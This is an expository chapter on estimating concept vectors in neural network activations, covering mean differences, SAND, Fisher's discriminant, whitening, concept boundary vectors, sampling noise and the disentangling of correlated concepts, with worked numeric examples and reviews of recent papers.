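The von Mises–Fisher argument for summing unit-length differences comes from *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, by Trung Nguyen and Yan Leng. They call their method SAND, for "sum of activation-based normalized differences".

The distribution's concentration, κ, doesn't affect the estimated direction. *Mixture of von Mises-Fisher distribution with sparse prototypes* (2022) gives the equation for the maximum-likelihood κ, which depends on the data only through the length of the average unit difference. That length is 0.75 for our three differences, so κ is about 2.3. If all the differences pointed the same way, κ would be infinite.

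#### The Euclidean and whitened versions

Nguyen and Leng allow for a map A from latent space to another space in which the distribution might fit better. They apply A to each difference d, scale the result to length 1, add up the results, and map the sum back with the inverse of A. Since the inverse undoes A, the direction is simply that of

sum of d/‖Ad‖.

The map changes the weight of each difference but not its direction. In the Euclidean version, A has no effect, and each difference is divided by its Euclidean length.

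The whitened version computes A from the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens in its vocabulary. If the rows of a matrix T are the centred embeddings, ‖Ad‖ is proportional to ‖Td‖. The name is slightly misleading because using the covariance of the token embeddings, rather than that of the encodings, doesn't make the encodings vary equally in every direction.

Suppose T stretches the second axis twice as much as the first. The third of our three differences then has a measured length of 20 instead of 10, and the sum is (2, 0.5), at 14.0 degrees instead of 26.6.

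In the LLaMA-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the whitened and Euclidean versions gave almost the same direction. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the narrow range of T's singular values in both models. These values measure how much T stretches different directions. If the largest were 1.5 times the smallest, switching versions could change the weight of one difference relative to another by a factor of at most 1.5. Their plots leave out the top and bottom 1 per cent of singular values, so a few may lie outside the plotted range. Both versions also nearly coincided with the mean difference.

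#### Results against principal components

Nguyen and Leng tested SAND on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. They estimated a truthfulness direction from six other questions, each with a true and a false answer, and used projections onto it to choose among the test answers. They compared this with the same procedure using the first principal component instead.

| Model | Principal component | SAND |
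|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 chat, 7 billion parameters | 58.2% | 59.7% |
| LLaMA-2 chat, 13 billion | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| LLaMA-2 chat, 70 billion | 69.8% | 71.1% |

The gains are 1.3 to 2 percentage points. On general-knowledge questions from OpenBookQA, the average over three base models rose from 59.2 to 64.2 per cent, mostly because the largest model improved by 9 points. On CommonsenseQA, the average rose by only 0.3 points.

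These comparisons leave out the mean difference. SAND nearly coincided with it in these models, so the results support averaging the differences over taking a principal component, but they provide little evidence about whether scaling the differences helps.

The von Mises–Fisher model also assumes that the differences scatter equally in all directions around the concept direction. In a real layer, encodings may vary far more along some directions than others. Scaling individual examples can't correct this, because it leaves the axes of latent space unchanged.

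### Standardising the units, and converting back

Multiplying the second unit's outputs by ten moved the mean difference for the striped photographs from 53 to 86 degrees. Standardisation removes this dependence on scale. Across the six photographs, the standard deviations are 1.71 for the first unit and 2.16 for the second. Dividing the entries of the mean difference (3, 4) by these gives (1.76, 1.85), which is at 46.5 degrees. We get the same vector if we first multiply the second unit's outputs by ten.

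However, the vector at 46.5 degrees belongs to the standardised space, so computing its cosine with a vector from the original space is meaningless, and adding it to original encodings is a mistake. If the second unit's standard deviation were 21.6, adding it would move the first unit about twelve times as far as the second, relative to how much each normally varies.

The correct conversion depends on what we want to preserve. If u is the vector in standardised space and s_j is the standard deviation of unit j, there are two cases:

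- To get the same probe scores from the original encodings, apart from a constant, divide each entry u_j by s_j.
- To make the same movement in the original space, multiply each entry u_j by s_j.

For the striped photographs, dividing the standardised vector by the standard deviations gives a probe at 39.8 degrees, and multiplying by them recovers the mean difference, a displacement at 53.1 degrees. One vector in standardised space therefore corresponds to two directions in the original space.

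Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) used the first conversion in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They trained logistic classifiers for sentiment on standardised encodings, then divided the weights by the standard deviations before computing any cosines. They point out that standardisation still has some effect after this conversion, because the training penalty applied to the standardised weights. The converted vector may therefore differ from the one that the same penalty would have produced on the original encodings.

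### Fisher's discriminant

Standardisation treats each unit separately. Fisher's discriminant also takes account of correlations between units. It is the direction v along which the gap between the two group averages is largest relative to the spread within the groups. If m is the mean difference and S is the covariance matrix of the encodings within the groups, averaged over the groups in proportion to their sizes, the objective is

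(v·m)² / (v·Sv).

The numerator is the squared gap along v, and the denominator is the variance of the projections within a group. Doubling v leaves the ratio unchanged.

We can maximise it by whitening. Let u = S^(1/2) v, where S^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is S. The ratio becomes

(u·S^(−1/2) m)² / ‖u‖²,

which is largest when u points along S^(−1/2) m, the mean difference in whitened space. Converting u back as a probe gives the direction

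v ∝ S^(−1/2) u = S⁻¹ m.

Converting the same u back as a displacement gives S^(1/2) u, which is m. The mean difference and Fisher's discriminant therefore both come from the same whitened vector u, converted back in two different ways.

Suppose we collect many more photographs and the group averages stay at (4, 4) and (1, 0). Within each group, the first unit has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 4, and the two are independent. Fisher's discriminant divides the mean difference (3, 4) by the variances 1 and 16, which gives (3, 0.25), at 4.8 degrees from the first unit's axis. The gap between the averages is 3.3 along this direction, compared with 5 along the mean difference, but the standard deviation within each group falls from 3.3 to 1.05.

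If the encodings are normally distributed, a random striped photograph has a higher projection than a random unstriped one 99 per cent of the time along Fisher's discriminant and 86 per cent of the time along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker note that, for normally distributed groups with the same covariance, no score separates the groups better than Fisher's discriminant by this measure.

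Whitening with the covariance of all the encodings gives the same direction as whitening with S. The two matrices differ only by a multiple of mmᵀ, which changes the length of the result but not its direction. Whitening therefore doesn't require the labels.

### From Fisher's discriminant to the mean difference

Dividing by a small variance makes an entry large, so errors in the estimated variances can have a large effect. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on the length of the vector. We maximise

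w·m − ½ w·Sw − ½λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is m − Sw − λw, and setting it to zero gives

w = (S + λI)⁻¹ m,

where I is the identity matrix. Scaled to length 1, these vectors form the regularised family that Sadeghi and Becker use to compare probing with steering. With λ at zero, the formula gives Fisher's discriminant. As λ grows, λI outweighs S, and the direction approaches the mean difference.

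The table shows this for the larger set of photographs, with λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within a group. Here τ = (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5.

| λ | Angle | Gap between averages | Standard deviation within a group | Gap divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8° | 3.32 | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| 0.1τ | 8.3° | 3.55 | 1.15 | 3.09 |
| τ | 27.3° | 4.50 | 2.04 | 2.21 |
| 10τ | 48.6° | 4.98 | 3.07 | 1.62 |
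| Without limit | 53.1° | 5.00 | 3.26 | 1.54 |

The penalised objective has a single maximum, so we can also reach it by gradient ascent. Starting from zero with λ = 0 and a step size of 1/16, the first step points along the mean difference. After ten steps the vector is at 9.9 degrees, and it takes 72 steps for its first entry to come within 1 per cent of its final value. The search is slow because the step size has to be small enough for the second unit, which varies much more than the first. In whitened space every direction has the same variance, so a single step of size 1 reaches the maximum. As with logistic regression, stopping early in the original space leaves the vector between the mean difference and the final vector.

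#### Why λ needs the right units

The effect of a given λ depends on its size relative to the variances in S. Multiplying every encoding by 100 multiplies S by 10,000. If λ stays at 8.5, the direction for the photographs then moves from 27.3 degrees to 4.8 degrees, although the concept has not changed.

A penalty of λ = 1 is about 100τ in the LLaMA model that Sadeghi and Becker studied, but only about 0.0002τ in their Gemma model, whose encodings vary far more. In our example, those ratios would put the vector at 53 and 5 degrees, respectively. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this inconsistency by setting λ to a multiple of each model's τ.

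This choice also gives λ a simple interpretation. Adding λI to S is equivalent, up to scale, to replacing S with

(1 − γ)S + γτI, where γ = λ/(λ + τ).

This is called shrinkage, because it moves all the variances towards their average. At λ = τ, the estimated covariance and the equal-variance matrix each have half the weight.

#### When the two ends coincide

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a condition under which dividing by S doesn't turn the vector: the encodings vary equally in every direction within the groups, so S is a multiple of I. The exact requirement is only that m be an eigenvector of S, meaning that S stretches m without turning it. The spread in other directions can then take any form.

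*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the mean difference stays close to the regularised discriminant if the variances, after adding λ, are not too unequal. If R is the largest of these variances divided by the smallest, a standard inequality shows that the cosine of the angle between the two directions is at least 2√R/(1 + R). For R = 2, the directions are at most about 19 degrees apart. For R = 16, as in our example without a penalty, the limit is about 62 degrees, and the actual angle is 48.

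Near the small-λ end of the family, Sadeghi and Becker report cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, which lies at the other end. These are angles of about 63 to 76 degrees, so accounting for the covariance changes the vector substantially in their models, unlike switching between the two versions of SAND.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

Sixty encodings in two groups can vary within those groups in at most 58 independent directions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in every direction orthogonal to these, so S has no inverse. The regularised formula still works for any positive λ. Sadeghi and Becker show that as λ approaches zero, the direction approaches the part of m that is orthogonal to all within-group variation. It therefore no longer approaches the true Fisher's discriminant.

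Within each group, the original six photographs vary only parallel to the line through (3, 5) and (5, 3). Removing the component of (3, 4) in that direction leaves (3.5, 3.5), at 45 degrees. Along this new direction, all the striped photographs have a projection of 5.66 and all the others 0.71, so the spread within each group appears to be zero. New photographs would almost certainly vary along the new direction too, but six examples are too few to measure that spread.

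Whitening also makes several objectives give the same direction in this situation. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) prove this for balanced groups whose whitened encodings vary in as many dimensions as their number allows. The maximum-margin direction then points along the sum of the examples minus the sum of the non-examples, which is the direction of the mean difference in whitened space, and every training encoding has the same margin.

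After full whitening, the direction of a logistic classifier's vector doesn't depend on when training stops. Gradient descent from zero starts along the mean difference, and since all the margins are equal, the encodings keep equal weights. The vector therefore grows longer during training without changing direction. However, full whitening relies completely on the estimated covariance.

Whitening can amplify noise, because it stretches the directions with the smallest estimated variance the most, and these may contain mainly noise. Holstege and colleagues find that this problem is severe when the number of dimensions is close to the number of encodings. They use a form of shrinkage that adjusts each variance separately instead of applying the same rule to all of them.

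### Whitening before training a classifier

The maximum margin is a distance in latent space, so a direction with large variation can provide a wide margin even if it has little to do with the concept. Holstege and colleagues show this by rewriting the problem in whitened coordinates. The maximum-margin classifier uses the shortest weight vector that gives every training encoding a large enough score. If v_k is its weight along whitened axis k and λ_k is the original variance along that axis, the squared length that it minimises is

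sum over k of v_k²/λ_k.

A maximum-margin classifier is biased towards high-variance axes because it can separate the classes along them with smaller weights. Training on whitened encodings removes the division by λ_k and, with it, this bias. Penalising the length of the weight vector in logistic regression produces the same bias, which whitening also removes.

They illustrate this with artificial data. One feature follows the true label closely, and another is five times as large but agrees with the label in only 90 per cent of the training cases. Without whitening, the classifier relies heavily on the larger feature and uses noise to fit the exceptions. With whitening, the true feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the larger one about 0.02, according to their formula for large data sets with more noise dimensions than examples.

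They then tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land. A classifier can do well on most of the pictures by looking at the background, so they measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Whitening the encodings of a ResNet-50 image network gave a worst-group accuracy 13.5 percentage points higher than no preprocessing and 23.6 points higher than standardisation, so standardisation was about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Standardisation equalises the variances of individual units but leaves the correlations between them, so combinations of units can still have very unequal variances.

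Whitening also helped on CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces and the misleading feature was gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where a language model judged how two sentences were related and the misleading feature was a negation word such as "not". The classifier moved to directions with less variance, but its accuracy on the worst group hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may need it. The same caution applies to a concept vector when the concept accounts for much of the variation in a layer, because whitening would reduce that concept's advantage over weaker features.

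## How does the choice of examples affect the vector?

The vector depends on which inputs the analyst chooses to encode, as well as on scaling and whitening, which change the encodings' relative positions. Different kinds of non-examples give different vectors, even with unlimited data. With limited data, two samples of the same kind of non-example also give different vectors, and the difference can be large.

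The striped photographs average (4, 4). If the non-examples are random photographs that average (1, 0), the mean difference is (3, 4), at 53 degrees. If they are dotted photographs that average (4, 1), the mean difference is (0, 3), at 90 degrees. The first unit responds to both stripes and dots, so it helps to tell stripes from random photographs but not from dots. Both vectors are correct, but the first describes what distinguishes striped photographs from photographs in general, while the second describes what distinguishes stripes from dots.

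Kim and colleagues suggested both kinds of non-example. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) use random ones throughout *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* because they are often easier to obtain. The paper also cites Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who showed that vectors for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity when they come from different image collections, and Nicolson and colleagues, who found that the vector can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

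### Concept boundary vectors

The mean difference gives every encoding in a group the same weight. Walker instead uses only the encodings where the two groups face each other, on the hypothesis that the boundary between two concepts carries much of the information about how they differ. He computes a concept boundary vector as follows:

1. For each example, find the nearest non-example.
2. For each non-example, find the nearest example.
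3. Keep a pair from line 1 only if its example is the nearest one to some non-example. Keep a pair from line 2 only if its non-example is the nearest one to some example.
4. In each remaining pair, subtract the non-example from the example and scale the difference to length 1.
5. Search for the vector that has the highest average cosine with these pair vectors.

Suppose the examples are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 10), and the non-examples are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −10). The nearest non-example to (2, 10) is (0, 1), but (2, 10) isn't the nearest example to any non-example, so line 3 drops that pair. It drops the pair from (0, −10) for the same reason. Both remaining pair vectors are (1, 0), so the boundary vector is at 0 degrees. The mean difference is (2, 6.7), at 73 degrees, because the two outliers move the averages apart along the second axis.

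The maximum-margin direction for these points is also at 0 degrees. In general, that direction depends only on the few encodings closest to the other group, while Walker averages over the whole boundary, so one odd pair usually distorts Walker's vector less. Mislabelled inputs are still a problem. A non-example mislabelled as an example lies among the other non-examples, so it is the nearest "example" to its neighbours and forms at least one pair. That pair may point in any direction, and after scaling it counts as much as a correctly labelled pair.

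The pseudocode in Walker's paper doesn't match his description. Its last loop goes through the pairs from line 1 again, whereas the description uses the pairs from line 2. Taken literally, the pseudocode keeps every pair from line 1, and the vector in our example turns to 24 degrees. It would also produce exactly one pair per example in every layer of a network, but Walker reports that the number of pairs falls in later layers, so his program presumably follows the description.

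#### The loss and the length of v

Walker's loss for a pair vector n is |1 − v·n|. Minimising it over the pairs gives the normalised sum of the pair vectors if v is fixed at length 1, but becomes a regression problem with a possibly different answer if v can have any length. The paper gives no condition on length, so it doesn't show which version Walker used. However, he describes the result in his online summary as the vector "most aligned" with the pair vectors, which fits the unit-length version better.

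If v starts at zero, the two versions give the same direction early in the search. The dot product of v with each n is still below 1, so every pair pulls v along its own n with the same strength, and v grows in the direction of the sum of the pair vectors. A pair starts to pull the other way once its dot product is greater than 1. With the pair vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and very small steps, v first grows to (1, 0.5), which is 26.6 degrees from the first axis. The first two pairs then hold the first entry at 1 while the third pair raises the second entry to 1, so v ends at 45 degrees.

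The free-length version therefore depends on when the search stops. It can also depend on the starting point, because many vectors usually have zero loss when there are fewer pairs than dimensions. Walker made 10,000 updates, each using a single pair vector. Anyone reproducing the method can avoid both dependencies by computing the normalised sum.

#### Tests on handwritten digits

Walker's main experiments use the digit classifier from his test of the two conditions for a faithful vector. He trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and took the encoding just before the output layer for each image it classified correctly. For every ordered pair of digits, he compared the boundary vector with a concept activation vector from a linear classifier.

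One test measures how fast the network's score for a digit changes as encodings move along the vector. Walker calls this the logit influence, since logits are a network's scores before it converts them to probabilities. Boundary vectors raised the target digit's score faster in almost all cases, and they also lowered the source digit's score more. But this rate is proportional to the vector's length. The paper doesn't mention scaling the two kinds of vector to a common length, so some of the advantage could come from the boundary vectors being longer.

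A second test doesn't have this problem. Walker pushed encodings of the digit 0 along each vector until the network classified them as 2, and measured the size of the push. The push along the boundary vector was smaller, both for the zeros near the boundary, which had helped determine the vector, and for the other zeros he tested, so overfitting to the boundary can't explain it. He then searched for changes to the images that would produce the same pushes, and the changed images for the boundary vector stayed closer to the originals.

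The third test checks whether the vector relating digit A to digit B, plus the one relating B to C, resembles the one relating A to C. Walker compared each sum with the vectors relating A to each of the eight digits other than A and B, and counted a success if the sum was most similar to the vector relating A to C. Boundary vectors succeeded much more often than concept activation vectors.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because mean differences pass the test automatically. If a, b and c are the average encodings of three digits, then (a − b) + (b − c) = a − c, whatever the network has learned. A high success rate may only show that a method gives vectors close to the mean difference, as we would expect from an average of differences. Walker didn't include the mean difference in any of the three tests. His results are good evidence against one way of training a classifier,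 but they don't show whether choosing pairs at the boundary is better than averaging all the examples.

#### Later layers and larger data sets

Walker also computed vectors at each layer of a vision transformer, a larger type of image network, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The boundary vectors were usually more consistent between layers 10 and 11, meaning that adding the layer-10 vector to an encoding and running the network for one more layer gave nearly the same result as adding the layer-11 vector at layer 11.

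The number of pairs fell in later layers, so the vector might have been overfitting to a few of them. Walker found that the vector still represented the relationship between the categories well, and he considers the number of pairs useful information about the boundary.

Geometry may explain both observations. When two groups are far apart, the distance between a point in one and a point in the other depends mostly on how close each one is to the opposite group. The few points in each group that are closest to the other group are then the nearest neighbours of all the points in it, so line 3 discards nearly every pair. But when the gap is much wider than the groups, any pair vector points roughly along the mean difference, so even one pair gives a reasonable answer.

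The number of distance calculations needed to find the pairs is proportional to the product of the two group sizes, and in Walker's timings the running time also grows roughly linearly with the number of dimensions. With 30 examples and 30 non-examples, the search takes negligible time. With 5,000 of each, it requires 25 million distance calculations per layer, while computing the mean difference takes only one pass through the data.

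### How far a small sample can turn the vector

For the mean difference, we can calculate the effect of sampling directly. Let m be the mean difference we would get from unlimited data. An estimate from n examples and N non-examples has a total variance, added up over all units, of

V = A/n + B/N,

where A is the total variance within the examples and B is the total variance within the non-examples. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of this noise is perpendicular to m, so the tangent of the angle between the estimate and m is about √V/‖m‖. Two independent estimates have a cosine of about ‖m‖²/(‖m‖² + V) with each other.

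The table applies these formulas to a layer with 4,096 units, where every unit has a variance of 1 within each group and the true mean difference has a length of 10.

| Examples | Non-examples | Angle to the true mean difference | Cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 59° | 0.27 |
| 30 | 300 | 51° | 0.40 |
| 30 | Unlimited | 49° | 0.42 |
| 300 | 300 | 28° | 0.79 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 9° | 0.97 |

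In this layer, a vector estimated from 60 inputs is 59 degrees from the true mean difference, closer to perpendicular than to parallel. It may still classify well, because the two groups are 10 standard deviations apart when projected onto the true mean difference and about 5 apart when projected onto a direction 59 degrees away.

#### The 1/N rule for classifiers

Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a concept activation vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random non-examples used to train it. They hold the concept examples fixed and vary only N, which reflects a common situation, since labelled examples are hard to get and random inputs are easy to get. If w is the weight vector of a logistic classifier trained with a penalty, and w∞ is its limit as N grows, then √N (w − w∞) approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. Ten times as many non-examples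 therefore gives a tenth of the total variance of w. They assume that the limit exists and prove the rate at which w approaches it. They prove similar results for the mean difference and for support vector machines.

Their experiments support this. For values of N from 10 to 300, they trained 50 vectors on different random samples, measured the variance of the vectors, and repeated the procedure ten times. The data included photographs of concepts such as "striped" and "zigzagged", census records, film reviews, and pairs of images and text. The variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout. The layer, normalisation, penalty and optimiser mostly affected the size of the variance, not how fast it fell.

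The rule covers only the noise from the non-examples. In the table, going from 300 non-examples to an unlimited number reduces the angle by less than 2 degrees, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the 30 examples. Concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, have about 50 examples on average, so a shortage of examples probably causes much of the error in many published vectors. Once there are several times as many non-examples as examples, collecting more examples is more useful than collecting more non-examples.

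*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats both groups as random samples and also describes a variance proportional to 1/N, where N now counts the examples in both groups. This holds only if both groups grow.

Wenkmann and Garreau found that, for a fixed amount of computing time, the mean difference had the lowest variance, partly because it is so fast to compute. They cite a measurement in which it was, on average, 46 times as fast as the alternative. They recommend that analysts who need a stable direction use the mean difference with as many non-examples as possible.

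#### Why the score may not settle

A stable concept vector can still give an unstable TCAV score. An image's sensitivity is the rate at which the class score rises as the image's encoding moves along the concept vector, and Kim and colleagues' TCAV score is the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of each sensitivity falls as 1/N, like that of the vector, but in most of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same as N increased.

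This happens because the score uses only the sign of each image's sensitivity. If an image's sensitivity would be exactly zero with unlimited data, noise at any finite N makes it positive or negative with nearly equal probability, however small the noise is. If the true sensitivity is small but non-zero, the sign eventually becomes reliable, but this can require a very large N. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of σ/√N and the true sensitivity is σ/100, the sign is reliable only when N is well above 10,000.

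Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random inputs into several sets, computing a vector and a score from each, and averaging the scores. The variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of sets. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller sets give noisier vectors, which offsets part of the gain. They instead use all the data for one vector and replace each image's yes-or-no vote with a smooth function of its sensitivity, so an image with a sensitivity near zero contributes about one half. Under a normal model of the noise, they can choose this function so that their score has the same average as the split-sample score and no larger variance. The two groups disagree only about the score, and both favour using all the data at once to estimate the vector itself.

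### Split-half agreement

An analyst can estimate the noise without knowing the true direction by splitting the data in half, computing a vector from each half and taking the cosine between the two vectors. Said and colleagues did this for a sentiment direction in English, Hausa and Yoruba. In each language, they collected 100 pairs of messages, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. Each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed one. They used ten topics to select a layer in each of four language models, then split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight 100 times. They kept all the pairs on a topic in the same group, so that the two vectors couldn't be similar just because their examples shared topics.

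With mean differences at the last token, the average cosine between vectors from two halves of the data ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa, and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. A classifier could still predict sentiment better than chance in every language. In the smallest model, for example, the two Yoruba vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.10, but a classifier at the same layer was right 62.5 per cent of the time.

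These cosines compare vectors that were each estimated from half the data. If the errors in the two halves are independent and the cosine between their vectors is r, the vector from all the data has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the vector we would get from unlimited data of the same kind. By this estimate, the English vector in the smallest model is about 16 degrees from its unlimited-data vector, and the Yoruba vector is about 65 degrees from its own. Said and colleagues use the same correction but warn that its assumptions may not hold for these encodings.

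#### Mean differences and classifier weights

They also compared mean differences with the weights of logistic classifiers trained on the same halves. The table shows five of the 23 combinations of model, language and encoding method.

| Model, language and encoding | Mean difference | Classifier weights | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, English, last token | 0.858 | 0.516 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
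| Gemma 4 E4B, English, last token | 0.877 | 0.676 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| AfroLlama, English, average over tokens | 0.460 | 0.371 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Hausa, average over tokens | 0.399 | 0.254 | −0.38 to 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Yoruba, last token | 0.105 | −0.016 | −0.27 to 0.51 |

The mean difference agreed better in all 23 combinations, but six of the intervals include zero, five of them for Yoruba. The comparison is also biased towards the mean difference, because Said and colleagues chose the layers at which mean differences agreed best and used one fixed penalty for the classifiers. A different penalty would probably have narrowed the gap, since a logistic classifier on balanced groups approaches the mean difference as its penalty grows, apart from the effect of standardisation. It is still believable that the mean difference agrees better, because a classifier trained on about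 60 messages in a space with far more dimensions can separate them in many ways, and the direction it finds depends heavily on a few difficult messages.

High agreement doesn't prove that the vector represents the intended concept. In AfroLlama, averaging over all the tokens of the Yoruba messages gave a cosine of 0.943 between vectors from different halves at one layer. But the vector at that layer mainly represented message length, since it had a cosine of 0.997 with a vector that separated long messages from short ones. Said and colleagues excluded layers where this overlap with length was 0.15 or more, which left no usable layer for that combination of model, language and averaging method in their main analysis.

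The source of the text also mattered. Said and colleagues tested Hausa and Yoruba translations of the English messages as well as messages by native writers. The median cosine between the vectors from native and translated text was 0.34 for human translation and 0.40 for machine translation. Noise alone would make these cosines low, so the researchers calculated the values to expect if both kinds of text had the same true direction. For machine-translated Hausa at the last token, the observed cosine was 0.17 to 0.33 below the expected value in the four models, and none of the four intervals for this gap included zero. This suggests a real difference between the two kinds of text, though the same doubts about the correction apply.

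### A distribution of directions

If every sample gives a different vector, an analyst could model the distribution of vectors instead of choosing one. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, call this a Gaussian concept subspace. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts that show the concept and 5,000 that don't. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a logistic classifier on the encodings, and repeated this 1,000 times. Then they fitted a normal distribution to the resulting vectors, treating each vector's entries as independent, and drew new vectors from near its centre.

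The classifier vectors for a concept mostly had cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 with each other, much higher than those in the multilingual study. This fits the 1/N rule, because each classifier here was trained on 2,000 texts instead of about 60. But the studies also differ in their concepts and models, and any two of the random subsets here share about a fifth of their texts, which raises the cosines a little.

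The width of the distribution shows how much a vector from 2,000 texts can be expected to vary, which is useful to know but isn't a property of the concept. By the 1/N rule, training each classifier on ten times as many texts would have narrowed the distribution, although the concept was the same. This is a simpler interpretation than the one Zhao and colleagues suggest, that the distribution captures several facets of a concept.

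They also used the vectors to make a Llama-2 model write joyful film reviews when the prompt asked for angry ones, and had GPT-4o rate the results. They tried nine steering strengths. The highest average joyfulness score was 2.98 for vectors drawn from within one standard deviation of the centre, 3.02 for a single classifier trained on all the data, and 1.80 for the mean difference.

The gap between the first two numbers is too small to mean anything. To steer the model, Zhao and colleagues averaged the vectors they had drawn, which gives a vector close to the centre of the distribution. Averages of vectors from within two, three, four and five standard deviations should also be close to the centre, yet their best scores ranged from 2.46 to 2.72. The scores of nearly identical vectors can therefore differ by 0.26 in this test. The low score for the mean difference is harder to dismiss, although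 it comes from one model and one task.

A concept that needs several directions, as "even number" might, requires a different method that estimates a subspace spanned by several vectors. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares five such estimators.

### Concepts that occur together

More data reduces noise, but it doesn't correct for differences between the examples and non-examples other than the concept. Larsen and colleagues computed their attribute vectors from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which beards and neckties often occur together because both are common in pictures of men. The vector for one therefore partly represents the other.

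Suppose a beard adds the vector b to an encoding and a necktie adds t, where b and t are perpendicular and equally long. A fifth of the people have beards. Of these, 30 per cent wear neckties, compared with 2 per cent of the others, a difference of 28 percentage points. Of the people with neckties, 79 per cent have beards, compared with 15 per cent of the people without neckties, a difference of 64 points. Even with unlimited data, the mean difference would therefore be b + 0.28t for "beard", which is 16 degrees away from b, and t + 0.64b for "necktie", which is 33 degrees away from t.

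#### A penalty on overlap

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, estimate the vectors for all the concepts together and penalise them for not being perpendicular. If C is the matrix with one concept vector in each row, they minimise

concept loss + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

Each entry of CCᵀ is the dot product of two concept vectors, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is therefore zero when every vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. α sets the penalty's weight. With α = 0, each vector depends only on its own concept, and with a very large α, the result can be almost any set of perpendicular vectors. The minimum has no simple formula, so the search for it uses gradient descent. It usually starts from pattern-based vectors, which are mean differences when the labels are yes or no.

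In our example, the two mean differences are 42 degrees apart. If the penalty turns both outward by the same amount until they are perpendicular, each ends up about 8 degrees from the correct direction, down from 16 and 33 degrees. Some error remains because the correlation had shifted one vector more than the other.

The improvement depends on b and t being perpendicular in the network. Some concepts overlap in meaning, and their directions may rightly be similar. Erogullari and colleagues found high cosines among the vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open". A smile usually raises the cheeks, so forcing these vectors to be perpendicular may remove part of the concept. Their method also has a version with separate weights for chosen pairs, which lets an analyst concentrate the penalty on overlaps that look accidental.

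#### What it gains and costs

Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on two image networks. They used CelebA, which has 40 labels, and FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which they paired certain beaks with certain tails 70 per cent of the time. The vectors became almost exactly perpendicular within 300 passes through the data.

The AUROC measured how well the vectors still detected their concepts. It is the probability that a random example has a higher projection than a random non-example. The average AUROC usually rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. It rose for some concepts and fell for others, with the largest gain for "pale skin" and the largest loss for "young". Of the α values tested, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, those between about 0.0001 and 1 gave perpendicular vectors with a good AUROC, and larger values made the AUROC drop sharply.

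Removing a "beard" vector's response to neckties can lower its AUROC while making it a better representation of beards. This can happen when the test photographs contain the same correlation between beards and neckties, because responding to neckties then helps the vector separate the two groups. A fairer test would use photographs in which neckties are equally common with and without beards.

The benefits are easier to see when the vectors are used to edit images. Larsen and colleagues' "man" vector also added a moustache to a face. Similarly, in a newer image generator, Erogullari and colleagues found that their ordinary "necktie" vector also added a moustache and glasses, while the perpendicular one added the necktie and changed the rest of the face much less. This evidence consists of a few sample pictures.

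In a quantitative test, they trained a network to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40 per cent of the blond photographs and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that the network learned to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of the rest. Removing the timestamp direction from the encodings using the ordinary vector slightly improved accuracy on photographs with a timestamp but significantly reduced it on clean ones, because the vector also contained other concepts. The network did well on both when they used the perpendicular vector instead.

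When labels for both concepts are available, a careful choice of examples can also remove the effect of neckties from the "beard" direction, without assuming that the two concepts' directions are perpendicular. We compute the mean difference for "beard" once among people with neckties and once among people without, then average the two results. In the simple model above, this gives exactly b. The estimate is noisier, however, because only 1.6 per cent of the people in that example wear a necktie and have no beard. A collection of 1,000 photographs would contain about 16 of them, and an average over 16 encodings is very unreliable in a layer with thousands of units. Giving less weight to the comparison among people with neckties reduces the noise and, in this model, doesn't change the direction that the estimate approaches as the number of examples grows.

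## What if the distance is measured in the network's later layers?

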